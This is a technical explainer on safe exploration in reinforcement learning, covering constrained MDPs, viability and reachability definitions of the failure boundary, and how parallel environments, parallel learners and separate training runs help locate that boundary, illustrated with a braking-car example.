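# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning: finding the boundary of failure with parallel runs

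## Learning by trial and error, and why the trials can do harm

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by attempting it repeatedly and adjusting its behaviour to improve a numerical score. Nobody shows the program the right move in each situation, so it has to try moves to find out which ones score well, and some of the moves it tries can break something or hurt someone. Safe exploration is the study of how to keep this learning from doing serious harm. One family of methods, drawn from robotics, control engineering and the training of language models, runs many copies of a task at the same time and compares successful and failed attempts to find out where acceptable behaviour ends.

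### The parts of a learning problem

Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, describe a mobile robot that collects empty drink cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. The program that makes the robot's decisions is the agent. Everything else is the environment, including the robot's own motors and sensors. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the current situation, which here is just whether the battery charge is high or low. The agent then picks an action. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, return to base and recharge. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The reward is +1 for each can, and −3 for a step in which the battery runs flat during a search and someone has to rescue the robot.

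A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. It can pick the same action every time it is in a given state (search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low) or choose between actions with set probabilities (when the charge is low, search one time in five). The aim is to find a policy with a high return, which is the total reward over time, often with later rewards counting a little less than earlier ones.

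Many tasks divide into episodes, which are attempts with a beginning and an end. If the robot starts every morning at its base with a full battery, each day is an episode, and returning the robot to its base and recharging it is the reset. A rollout is the record of all or part of an episode under a given policy, listing each state, action, reward and next state in order. Usage is loose, and OpenAI's tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* treats "episode" and "rollout" as synonyms.

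In a real office a reset takes work, because someone has to find the robot and carry it home. In a simulator, a program that computes how the environment would respond to each action, a reset is instant and a flat battery harms nobody. For this reason, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credited simulators with most of the field's successes up to that time.

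### How the agent learns from what it tried

Many methods learn a critic alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards if it keeps acting as it does now. Suppose the can robot's critic rates low charge at 10 and high charge at 11. The robot searches on low charge, finds two cans and stays on low charge. The reward plus the rating of the state it ends up in is 2 + 10 = 12, so the old rating of 10 seems 2 too low, and the program raises it slightly. If the battery had died, rescuers would have recharged the robot, the sum would have been −3 + 11 = 8, and the program would have lowered the rating slightly. The full rule multiplies the later rating by a discount slightly below one. Over thousands of steps, these corrections also lower the ratings of states that tend to come before a bad outcome.

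The policy update uses the same surprise. If an action turned out better than the critic's estimate, the update makes the policy more likely to choose it in that state; if it turned out worse, less likely. In the one-step version that Sutton and Barto set out, the policy depends on a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network, and each step changes them by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

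Here $\delta$ is the surprise (+2 or −2 in the example), $\alpha$ is a small step size, and the last term is the direction to move $\theta$ to make action $a$ more probable in state $s$. Other versions wait for the end of the episode and use the whole return. This makes the update noisy, because the same total raises or lowers the probability of every action in the rollout, including many that had nothing to do with the outcome. *Policy Gradients*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, reduces the noise by averaging the update over a batch of rollouts, which is one reason to run several copies of a task in parallel.

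If no rollout contains an action, the critic can only extrapolate from other cases, and the policy update has no outcome to work from. So the agent has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that look worse than the best one it knows. A can-collecting robot that tried waiting first and then always waited would never learn that searching brings in more cans. In the simplest method, epsilon-greedy exploration, the agent usually takes the best-looking action but takes a random one with some small probability.

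A random choice gives a dangerous action the same chance as a harmless one. The problem is worst at the start of training, when nearly everything the agent does is close to random. Sutton and Barto describe a 2016 experiment in which Reddy, Celani, Sejnowski and Vergassola trained an agent to fly a simulated glider in a turbulent cube of air, one kilometre along each side. Before learning, the agent picked its manoeuvres at random and the glider quickly lost height. After a few hundred episodes, each lasting two and a half simulated minutes, it climbed by spiralling inside the rising air, and the number of times it touched the ground fell to nearly zero as training went on. The agent learned partly from its early contacts with the ground, which would have been crashes with a real glider.

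### Reward and cost

The can robot's −3 penalty puts harm and achievement on one scale. This is convenient, but it can go wrong, as a little arithmetic with made-up figures shows. Suppose a successful search brings in two cans and a wait brings in one. A search on high charge leaves the charge low half the time, and a search on low charge drains the battery one time in ten.

A robot that always searches, even when this lets the battery die, spends an average of two steps on high charge and ten on low charge between rescues. It earns 2 per step on high charge and an average of 1.5 per step on low charge, including the occasional −3 for a rescue. Its total is 19 over twelve steps, or about 1.58 per step. The careful policy, which recharges whenever the charge is low, earns 2 on each of two steps and nothing on the third, or about 1.33 per step. Judged by reward alone, the policy that needs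 a rescue every twelve steps on average is better. A penalty of −6 would make the two policies equal, and a harsher one would favour recharging. But a designer who wants the robot to rarely need rescuing could not work out the number 6 without first knowing how many cans lie around the office and how the battery behaves.

Ray and colleagues make this objection more generally, arguing that designers cannot work out the right penalty from the desired level of safety before running the learning algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing. They propose keeping safety out of the reward and recording harm or broken safety rules as a separate number, called a cost. In Safety Gym, the collection of simulated robot tasks they published with the paper, the cost is by default 1 on any step where the robot does something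 unsafe, such as knocking into a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise.

OpenAI's announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns a fare for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine never changes, a high enough fare makes reckless driving profitable. If the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, the algorithm can raise the fine during training until the car stays within that rate.

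The usual mathematical model for this is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the set-up described so far, with states, actions and rewards, on the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a limit on it:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

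Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\max_{\pi}$ means searching for the best one. $\tau$ is a rollout, and $\tau \sim \pi$ means that the agent produced it by following $\pi$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, an average over all the rollouts the policy could produce, weighted by their probability. The steps of an episode are numbered from $t = 0$ to $T$, $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $d$ is the cost limit, which a person chooses. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among those whose total cost per episode is on average no more than $d$. If the can robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever its battery dies, a limit of $d = 0.1$ allows an average of one rescue every ten working days.

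This is still the usual starting point. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses nearly the same formula, and *SGPC* (2026) uses a variant that discounts later rewards and costs.

Return and cost still conflict when they are measured separately. On the 18 Safety Gym tasks with constraints, Ray and colleagues ran a standard algorithm that ignored cost, and scaled the results so that its return and excess cost both equalled 1. A version with a self-adjusting penalty reduced excess cost to 0.026, but its return fell to 0.24. They had filled these environments with obstacles to make the task compete with safety, and the loss of return will differ in other environments.

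The same paper also considers the objection that this method may only move the difficulty elsewhere, since somebody has to write the cost function, and a badly written one can leave out a danger just as a badly written reward can. The paper replies that programs can learn costs from human judgements, as they already learn rewards, and that a rule against hitting people should carry over from one job to the next, unlike a reward for assembling one particular product. The claim that such rules carry over is plausible, but the paper offers it as a conjecture, and it does not help with a danger that nobody thought of.

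The limit in the formula applies to an average. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) gives the example of an industrial process that must stay below a maximum temperature, and points out that a CMDP does not forbid any single violation but only keeps the expected cost down over many episodes. That is probably good enough for flat batteries but not for a vessel that might burst, and stricter definitions of safety exist for such cases. The limit also applies only to the policy that comes out of training, so a learner could breach it thousands of times during training and still produce a valid solution.

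### The safe exploration problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a much-cited paper, lists safe exploration among five research problems about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that no designer intended. The problem is how to ensure that an agent's exploratory actions do not have "negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploration". This wording allows some harm if what the agent learns is worth it. The paper's example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical outlet.

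"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" points out that a bad move in a video game loses the agent some points, while a bad move outside games can destroy the agent or trap it in a state it can't leave. A robot helicopter, for example, may fly into the ground. Common exploration methods either act at random or treat whatever is unfamiliar as promising, and neither approach tries to avoid danger. More sophisticated exploration could be even worse, because an agent that consistently follows a bad plan may do more damage than one that acts at random. The paper also suggests that a little prior knowledge is often enough to tell which actions are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

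Engineers can use simple safeguards in simple cases. OpenAI described a factory robot arm that flails at the start of its training and might hit someone nearby, and suggested a barrier around it or a switch that stops it when a person comes close. Amodei and colleagues mention a helicopter with a built-in routine that overrides the policy and gains height whenever the ground is too near. Such measures work if there are few ways to fail and the designers know them all beforehand. An agent that runs a power grid could fail in many ways, and nobody could be sure of having listed them all.

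Language models now also learn by trial and error, acting through tools and computer environments instead of motors. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), for instance, the policy is a language model, an action is either a call to an external tool or a final answer, and the reward depends on whether that answer is correct.

One way to avoid harm is to let the agent fail in a simulator or some other copy of its task. Amodei and colleagues favoured exploring there as much as possible, but expected that some exploration would always have to happen in the real world, because no simulator captures every complex situation. Three years later, Ray and colleagues predicted a shift towards training directly in the real world, especially for systems that deal with people. Demonstrations, built-in rules and prior knowledge can prevent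 some of an agent's mistakes, but to learn to avoid the rest by trial and error, it needs examples of failure as well as success. The remaining question is where those failures should happen.

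## Where the boundary of failure lies

A recording of a crash shows when it happened, but the last chance to prevent it usually came earlier. To learn from failed rollouts, an engineer has to find that earlier moment. This requires separate terms for states that have already failed, states that are bound to fail, and states that lead to failure only because the policy is poor. A car heading for a wall can illustrate all three.

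### A car and a wall

The car drives straight at the wall at speed $v$, with distance $d$ still to go. It cannot steer, and its brakes can slow it by at most $a$. (In this example $d$ and $a$ no longer stand for a cost limit and an action.) Under full braking the car stops after $v^2/(2a)$ metres, so it can avoid the wall only if

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, with brakes that manage 5 m/s², the stopping distance is 40 m.

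A failure state is one that counts as failure itself, which here means contact with the wall. An unrecoverable state is not yet a failure, but no choice of actions from it can avoid one. The car is in an unrecoverable state 30 m from the wall, where it is still intact but will hit the wall two seconds later even under full braking. The failure boundary separates states from which the car can avoid the wall from states from which it can't. This boundary depends on speed as well as distance. It lies 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s and 90 m from the wall at 30 m/s.

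Now suppose the agent's policy brakes at only 3 m/s². At 20 m/s this policy needs 66.7 m to stop, so it crashes from anywhere closer. The distance of 66.7 m is the policy's failure boundary. Between 40 m and 66.7 m the state is recoverable, but the policy fails anyway. Such a state is unsafe, meaning that its risk of failure under the current policy exceeds an accepted level. (Nothing in this example is random, so the risk is either zero or one.)

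The safe set contains the states from which the agent currently knows, or confidently estimates, that it can avoid failure. If tests have shown only that the brakes provide at least 4 m/s² of deceleration, an agent moving at 20 m/s can be sure of stopping only from 50 m or more away, so the safe set at that speed starts at 50 m.

| Distance at 20 m/s | Full braking, 5 m/s² | Current policy, 3 m/s² | In the safe set? |
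|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | crashes | crashes | no |
| 45 m | stops | crashes | no |
| 55 m | stops | crashes | yes |
| 70 m | stops | stops | yes |

The state in the 55 m row is in the safe set and is also unsafe. The agent has enough information to stop from there, but its present policy would not.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) formalizes how an agent's knowledge of its environment limits what it can safely do. Its model of the environment gives a set of possible next states for each action, wide enough to contain the true one. An action is acceptable only if every state in that set is free of violations and offers another acceptable action. A less certain model produces larger sets and leaves fewer acceptable actions, so a badly informed agent has a small safe set even in a harmless environment.

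A safe run is also stronger evidence about the boundary than a crash. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) uses a similar example of a car that must not hit the car in front, where the boundary depends on the available braking and the initial difference in speed. Yu and colleagues point out that if nothing is random, a run that stays safe proves that the starting conditions were survivable, but a crash doesn't prove that they weren't, since the policy may simply have been bad. An engineer could use a log full of crashes from 55 m to see where the 3 m/s² policy fails, but not to determine whether the brakes could have stopped the car.

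Researchers define these terms differently. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) uses "safe state" for every state that has not yet failed, which would include the car at 30 m. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Safe Sets* (Thananjeyan, 2022) defines safe sets as the parts of the state space where safety is highly probable under the current policy, which would exclude the car at 55 m.

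### Viability

Control theorists call the set of all recoverable states the viability kernel. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define it as

$$\{\, s : \text{there is a policy } \pi \text{ such that } s_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \,\}$$

where $F$ is the set of failure states and $s_t$ is the state that $\pi$ reaches after time $t$ when it starts from $s$. For the car, the kernel is every combination of speed and distance with $v^2/(2a) \le d$. The edge of the kernel is the failure boundary. A controller that merely refuses to enter $F$ on the next step is not enough, because by the time the next step would be a crash the car left the kernel long ago.

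*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) adds a measure of how close a state is to the edge of the kernel, based on how many of the available actions keep the agent inside it. Suppose the car chooses its braking once a second, anywhere from zero to 5 m/s². At 20 m/s with 60 m left, every choice is acceptable, because after a second of coasting the car has 40 m left and can still just stop. At the same speed with 45 m left, it has to brake at 3.6 m/s² or more during the next second, and with 40 m left it has to brake at the full 5 m/s².

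A program can learn this measure by trial. In Heim and colleagues' method, it records a zero for any action that leads straight to failure, and otherwise records the current estimate for the state that follows. With enough trials, the zeros spread back to the states from which failure was inevitable. In a simulation of a running robot, reduced to a weight on a springy leg, the program found a slightly cautious version of the viable set in 500 trials, of which 8 per cent ended in failure. Along most of the boundary the measure shrank gradually, so the program could infer the boundary's location with few failures or none, but along one stretch the measure dropped abruptly and the program had to fail many more times. The number of failures needed to locate a boundary seems to depend a good deal on whether there is any warning before it.

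*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) had earlier sorted states into three grades. A transition is fatal if its reward falls below a chosen threshold. A state is supercritical if no policy can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition from it. It is critical if it is not supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state. All other states are safe. With one decision a second, the car at 20 m/s is supercritical closer than 40 m, critical from 40 m up to 60 m, and safe beyond 60 m. The critical grade is the useful addition because it marks the states where a policy can still guarantee avoiding failure, but a single careless action can remove that guarantee.

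The paper's test case, a simplified gas turbine, shows that a supercritical state can earn a high reward. Burning more fuel earns more reward, but at high fuel levels the combustion chamber hums, and heavy humming damages the turbine. At each step the controller can change the fuel level, which runs from 0 to 1, by at most 0.05, and the humming is roughly multiplied by twice the new fuel level. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 1, the paper's formula gives a reward of about 3.2, close to the maximum of about 3.6, so an agent that judged safety by its current reward would rate this state among the safest. But even if the controller cuts the fuel by the full 0.05 at every step, the humming grows almost ninefold in six steps, and the reward falls to about −1.7, below the fatal threshold of −1. No other sequence of actions does better, so failure is already unavoidable.

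### The worst moment of the best attempt

The viability kernel says whether a state is recoverable, and the reachability value function says by how much. Let $g(s)$ be the safety margin in state $s$, positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the car the margin is the distance to the wall, with the wall treated as a line that the car could overshoot. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ g(s_t)$$

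This value function gives the smallest margin that occurs at any time under the policy that makes this margin as large as possible. Because it depends only on the worst moment, a good hour can't make up for a bad second, as it can with an ordinary value function that adds up rewards over time.

For the car the best policy is full braking and the worst moment is when it comes to rest, so $V = d - v^2/(2a)$. At 20 m/s the value is +20 m at a distance of 60 m, zero at 40 m and −10 m at 30 m. The failure boundary is where the value is zero. (Some authors reverse the signs. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, the value is a violation to minimise, so zero means that the agent can stay out of trouble.)

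The traditional way to compute $V$ is on a grid of states, which quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. Reinforcement learning offers an alternative because the value obeys a recursion much like the critic's. The value of a state is either its own margin or the value of the best next state, whichever is smaller:

$$V(s) = \min\{\, g(s),\ \max_{s'} V(s') \,\}$$

Here $s'$ ranges over the next states that the agent can choose to reach. Repeated updates with this formula need not settle on the right answer. According to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Fisac and colleagues fixed this in 2019 with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives

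$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\{\, g(s),\ \max_{s'} V(s') \,\}$$

The discount makes learning stable, but it can also move the boundary. For the car at 30 m that can no longer avoid a crash, again with one decision a second, the formula gives about −3 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, which correctly marks the state as unrecoverable. When $\gamma$ is 0.8, it gives about +3, which wrongly marks the state as recoverable. The formula then gives too much weight to the current margin of 30 m and too little to the crash two seconds away.

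There are two ways to deal with the error that discounting introduces. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) relies on this error vanishing as $\gamma$ approaches one. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) changes the recursion so that the discounted value is zero exactly where it should be, and its numerical results closely match the grid solutions. Readers need to know which method was used to interpret a boundary taken from a learned value function.

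### Being able to go back

A system that avoids failure forever can still get stuck. If the car has no reverse gear and stops 5 m from the wall, it will never crash, but it can't get back to the garage. Heim and colleagues describe a similar case in a toy model of a hovering spaceship with five possible positions. From the third position, the spaceship can avoid a crash forever with the right thrust but can't climb back to the first two. From the fourth, a crash is unavoidable, and the fifth is the crash itself.

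Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, defined safety as the ability to return. Most theories of exploration had assumed that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy, so no mistake is permanent. This is false for a helicopter that can crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the agent to policies under which, if someone recalls it at a random time, a return policy can bring it back to its starting state with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. They compare this with a skier who avoids a slope into a valley that has no lift.

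A list of safe states would not be enough, because the same action in the same state can be acceptable in one policy and not in another. For example, if a step breaks the robot one time in five, a policy with a safety level of 0.8 may take that step once but not twice, since taking it twice lowers the chance of survival to 0.64.

In another of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, the agent knows that one of two exits leads back but not which one, and the wrong choice can't be undone. They count going there as unsafe. A way back is little use to an agent that doesn't know how to take it, for the same reason that the car's safe set starts at 50 m and not at 40 m.

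Deciding whether any policy meets this definition is NP-hard, so in practice no known algorithm is fast on every large case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Checking that an agent can return is also not enough by itself. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016), a simulated Mars rover exploring an area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater and a hill also had to check for dangerous terrain. The return check alone ruled nothing out, because the rover's model of the terrain connected every place with every other. When the rover checked only for dangerous terrain, it soon reached a spot with no safe path onwards.

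Requiring that the car always have a way back makes some recoverable states unacceptable. Whether this is sensible depends on how hard a rescue would be. For a rover on Mars, being stuck is as bad as being broken, but if an office robot's battery runs flat, someone can just carry it home.

### Recoverability as a probability

All of this assumes that someone can work out what the best policy would do. For a robot arm that uses a camera to handle objects, nobody can write down a formula like $v^2/(2a)$. But a simulator can start the arm in a given state, run the current policy from there many times, and count how often it succeeds.

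Chen, Cao and Shou (2026), in *Where Success Breaks*, build their definition on such a count. They work with vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The recoverability of state $s$ under policy $\pi$ with $k$ steps left is

$$\rho_{\pi}(s, k) = \Pr[\,\pi \text{ succeeds within } k \text{ more steps, starting from } s\,]$$

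A state counts as recoverable under the policy if this probability is at least a threshold $\varepsilon$. The rollout crosses the boundary at the first step where the probability falls below $\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues call this crossing the "failure boundary", but it is specific to one policy, so it corresponds to the 66.7 m border in the car example, not the 40 m one.

The search for crossings used 192 failed rollouts. The simulator was reset to states along each rollout, and the policy ran 16 to 32 times from every state probed. $\varepsilon$ was set at 0.5, and the check was repeated at 0.35 and 0.2. With 16 runs, a state whose true chance of success is one half will typically give an estimate between about 0.38 and 0.62, so a single crossing is only approximate. The method also requires returning to an exact state, which is possible in a suitable simulator but not in a real kitchen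 or on a real road.

Unlike viability, this definition uses probability and depends on whether the robot will finish the task, not just whether it will avoid disaster. A robot that has gently put the block down in the wrong place with two seconds left has done no harm, but it is past the boundary by this measure. The boundary also depends on the number of steps left, so the same position can be recoverable early in a rollout and unrecoverable near the end. This boundary is probably more useful for training a robot to do its job, but a boundary meant to prevent damage would need to count harm rather than unfinished tasks.

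The choice of $\varepsilon$ is a matter of judgement. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the crossing marks the point after which the policy is more likely to fail than to succeed. That threshold is reasonable for a task with a block and a coaster, but few people would accept it for a car.

### When the boundary is hard to place

#### Noise

Suppose wet patches can reduce the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s² at any moment. The usual approach with a limited disturbance like this is to assume the worst. The reachability value in "A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning" does this by letting an opponent choose the most harmful disturbance while the agent chooses the best reply. The border at 20 m/s then moves from 40 m to 50 m. An agent that merely doesn't know how good its brakes are also has to keep 50 m away, but more testing can resolve that uncertainty, whereas it can't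 remove the wet patches.

If the noise has no limit, the worst case is always a crash and the viability kernel is empty. Even an unavoidable one-in-10,000 chance of failure per step leaves about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and almost none of surviving 100,000. Eisele and colleagues therefore define viability over a limited time. A state is viable if some policy stays out of failure for $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$. The boundary then depends on the choice of $T$ and $\delta$. In the example, with $T$ set to 1,000, no state is viable if $\delta$ is 0.05, but some are if $\delta$ is 0.1.

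#### A policy that improves

As the car's policy learns to brake harder, going from 3 to 4 to 5 m/s², its failure boundary moves from 66.7 m to 50 m to 40 m. It stops there because the brakes can't slow the car any faster. Labels from earlier rollouts can become wrong as the policy improves. For example, a crash from 55 m at 3 m/s² doesn't show that the car would crash from there at 4 m/s², when it needs only 50 m to stop.

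Chen and colleagues measured such a shift. Their training rewarded the robot for the stages of a task it completed and penalised the stage where it broke down. After training, the robot crossed the boundary 31 steps later in rollouts of at most 400 steps. Its chance of success rose by 21.3 percentage points in states near the old boundary, but by only 3.8 points in states deep on the failing side. Some of those deep states may be unrecoverable for any policy, while others may be ones the robot has not yet learned to handle. The measurements cannot distinguish between the two.

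#### A failure that shows up late

The car at 30 m takes two seconds to hit the wall, so a recording that stops after one second contains no failure, and a program that sorts rollouts by outcome would count it as a success. Longer delays also weaken the learning signal. Massiani and colleagues analyse a robot that drives along a shelf and breaks when it hits the floor. They deliberately use a bad reward function that rewards the robot for time spent falling, so the penalty for breaking has to outweigh that reward. Because the agent discounts the future, the required penalty grows exponentially with the duration of the fall. With their settings, it is about 4 if the fall lasts one unit of time and about 295 if it lasts five.

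Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty is always enough if nothing is random and there is a limit on how long a doomed agent can put off failure, and that a larger penalty does no harm to the optimal policy. The proof is about perfect solutions, and they accept that huge penalties can spoil exploration in practice, so their result is consistent with Ray and colleagues' warning about severe penalties. It doesn't cover tasks where the designer tolerates some risk, such as the can robot's, which allows one rescue every ten days. They advise penalising the earliest event that makes failure certain, which for this robot means going over the edge of the shelf, but an engineer can only do that after finding out where the edge is.

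#### Harm that nobody has defined

Every boundary in this section depends on which states someone chose to count as failures. Heim and colleagues note that this choice can be arbitrary, and for their running robot they counted turning back as well as falling over. Chen and colleagues wrote their success conditions by hand, requiring the block to end up within 2.5 cm of the centre of the coaster and tilt by no more than five degrees. In the turbine, the state with a fuel level of 0.9 is doomed only because the threshold is −1. If the operators could accept rewards down to −3, the boundary would move and this state would no longer be doomed, because the controller could cut the fuel at every step and keep the worst reward at about −2.8.

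Where people disagree about what counts as harm, the boundary has to be drawn from the whole list of harms at once. Drawing a boundary for each definition and keeping to the states that are recoverable under all of them does not work in general, because avoiding one harm can cause another. Suppose the car at 30 m has a steering wheel and the pavement beside the road is full of people. The car can avoid the wall by swerving or avoid the people by driving straight on, but it can't do both, so the state is recoverable with respect to each danger separately but not both together. Adding one harm to the list can therefore make states unrecoverable that were recoverable under every earlier item.

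## What is run in parallel and what the runs share

An engineer doing many runs at once has to decide what to copy and what the copies should share, and this determines which failures the engineer can find. Three arrangements are common, and all three are called "parallel runs".

| Arrangement | What the engineer copies | What the copies share | What failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel environments | the task | one policy and one learner | situations in which the current policy breaks |
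| Parallel learners | the task and the agent | data, a policy or both | failures that one policy runs into and another avoids |
| Separate training runs | the whole training | only the program and its settings | failures that depend on chance in training |

### Parallel environments

With parallel environments, one learner runs one policy in many copies of a task. At each step, the program feeds the observations from all the copies through the policy as a batch, gets back one action for each copy, and advances every copy by one step. After a fixed number of steps, the learner updates the policy using the records from all the copies, which then continue with the new policy. With 1,024 copies and 25 steps between updates, each update draws on 25,600 steps of experience.

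Robotics researchers run parallel simulations on graphics processors, which apply the same calculation to thousands of numbers at once. Older set-ups computed the physics on an ordinary processor and ran the neural network on a graphics processor, so the program had to keep moving data between the two. Newer simulators run both on the graphics processor. According to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), this cut the time to train a robot on many tasks from days or weeks on thousands of processor cores to hours on a single graphics processor.

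Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of legged robots at once and trained a walking policy in under four minutes for flat ground and in twenty minutes for uneven ground. Similar training times came later for humanoid robots, which have more joints to control. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained walking policies for two humanoid models in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. For the harder task of reproducing a recorded human dance, they used 16,384 simulated copies on four graphics processors. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) also describes training in minutes on consumer hardware.

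The copies reveal failures because they run under different conditions. In Seo and colleagues' walking tasks, the simulator shoves each robot every five to ten seconds, or every one to three seconds in the hardest version. It also varies the ground, the friction, the robot's mass and the delay before its motors respond. An episode ends as soon as any part of the robot except its feet touches the ground. Seo and colleagues used this variety to make the policy robust, but an engineer could also sort the records of these runs by ground and friction to see where the robot falls under the current policy. The sorted records would sample that policy's failure boundary, but they wouldn't show what a better policy could survive.

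Running more copies of the simulator will not reveal a mistake in it, because every copy has the same mistake. Seo and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to try the policy on a real robot, correct the simulator where it does not match the robot's behavior, and train again. They want training to be fast mainly because engineers have to repeat this cycle many times.

*Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes parallel environments for a task with a cost limit. A central controller sends the current policy to several workers. Each worker runs the policy in its own copy of the environment and returns estimates of the reward, the cost and the direction in which to change the policy. The controller averages these estimates and updates the policy.

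Averaging reduces noise but discards the location of the failures. If one worker in ten crashes at a cost of 10 and the other nine incur no cost, the average is 1, and an engineer can't tell from it which starting state led to the crash. Finding the boundary requires keeping the individual rollouts. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safe exploration during training. In their experiment on a control problem, the starting policy exceeded the cost limit, and it took about 100 updates to bring the cost within it.

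### Parallel learners

Parallel learners are agents that explore separately and share data or a policy. They might control robots that are all learning the same job, or each might serve one user of a website.

*Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Shitanda, Omura and colleagues, 2026) ran 24,576 copies of simulated robot tasks, most of them for robot hands. The copies were divided into six blocks of 4,096, each with its own policy. Five follower policies explored, and a leader policy learned from their rollouts as well as its own. The design comes from *SAPG* (Singla, Agarwal and Pathak, 2024), which found that adding copies stops helping after a point if they all run the same policy.

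When one policy crashes, running other learners from the same state can show whether the crash was avoidable. Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s and is 45 m from an obstacle. If a learner that brakes at 3 m/s² crashes and another that brakes at 5 m/s² stops, the first learner's policy caused the crash. From 30 m both crash, so the runs don't show whether another policy could have stopped in time. A crash by all the learners is stronger evidence that the state is unrecoverable if the learners are more varied, but it doesn't prove it.

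### Separate training runs

Separate training runs repeat the whole training process from the start. Each run has its own random seed, a number that fixes every random choice in the run, such as the starting weights of the neural network and the exploratory actions. Each run produces a policy, and comparing these policies shows which failures depend on chance.

Such comparisons rest on far fewer training runs than the number of simulated robots suggests. Shitanda and colleagues trained every method five times on each task. Each training used 24,576 copies of the task, so five trainings involved 122,880 copies but produced only five final policies. Bharthulwar, Tao and Su (2025) ran ten trainings per method in the main comparison of *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*.

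The differences between trainings can be large. Shitanda and colleagues tested population-based training, in which several agents learn with different settings and the program periodically replaces the worst of them. On a task where two robot arms have to turn an object, its five trainings had an average score of 26.4 with a standard deviation of 11.1, while Shitanda and colleagues' own method averaged 35.3 with a standard deviation of 2.8. Someone who ran population-based training only once could easily have got a much better or much worse policy than is typical.

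A single training run can't show whether a failure comes from the task or from the policy that run happened to learn, even with thousands of parallel copies, because the copies all share one policy. If an unlucky start leaves that policy with a tendency to drop the object, it will have that tendency in every copy, and the drops will look like a difficulty of the task. A second run that produces a policy without this tendency shows that the failure was avoidable. If the policies from all the runs fail in the same place, the cause is more likely to be something the runs shared, such as the reward function or an unrecoverable state. Five or ten runs can still miss an uncommon flaw.

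### Saving time costs runs

Runs that take place at the same time can't use each other's results, so a parallel search usually needs more runs than a sequential one. In the braking car example, the car approaches the wall at 20 m/s and brakes as hard as it can, at 5 m/s², so it needs 40 m to stop. Suppose the engineer doesn't know this distance, and knows only that the car will crash if it starts braking 0 m from the wall and will stop in time if it starts 100 m away.

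The engineer can start ten cars at evenly spaced distances of 9.1 m, 18.2 m and so on up to 90.9 m. The four that start at 36.4 m or closer crash and the other six stop, so the border lies between 36.4 m and 45.5 m. A second round places ten cars inside that gap, about 0.8 m apart. The four that start at 39.7 m or closer crash, and the next car, at 40.5 m, stops.

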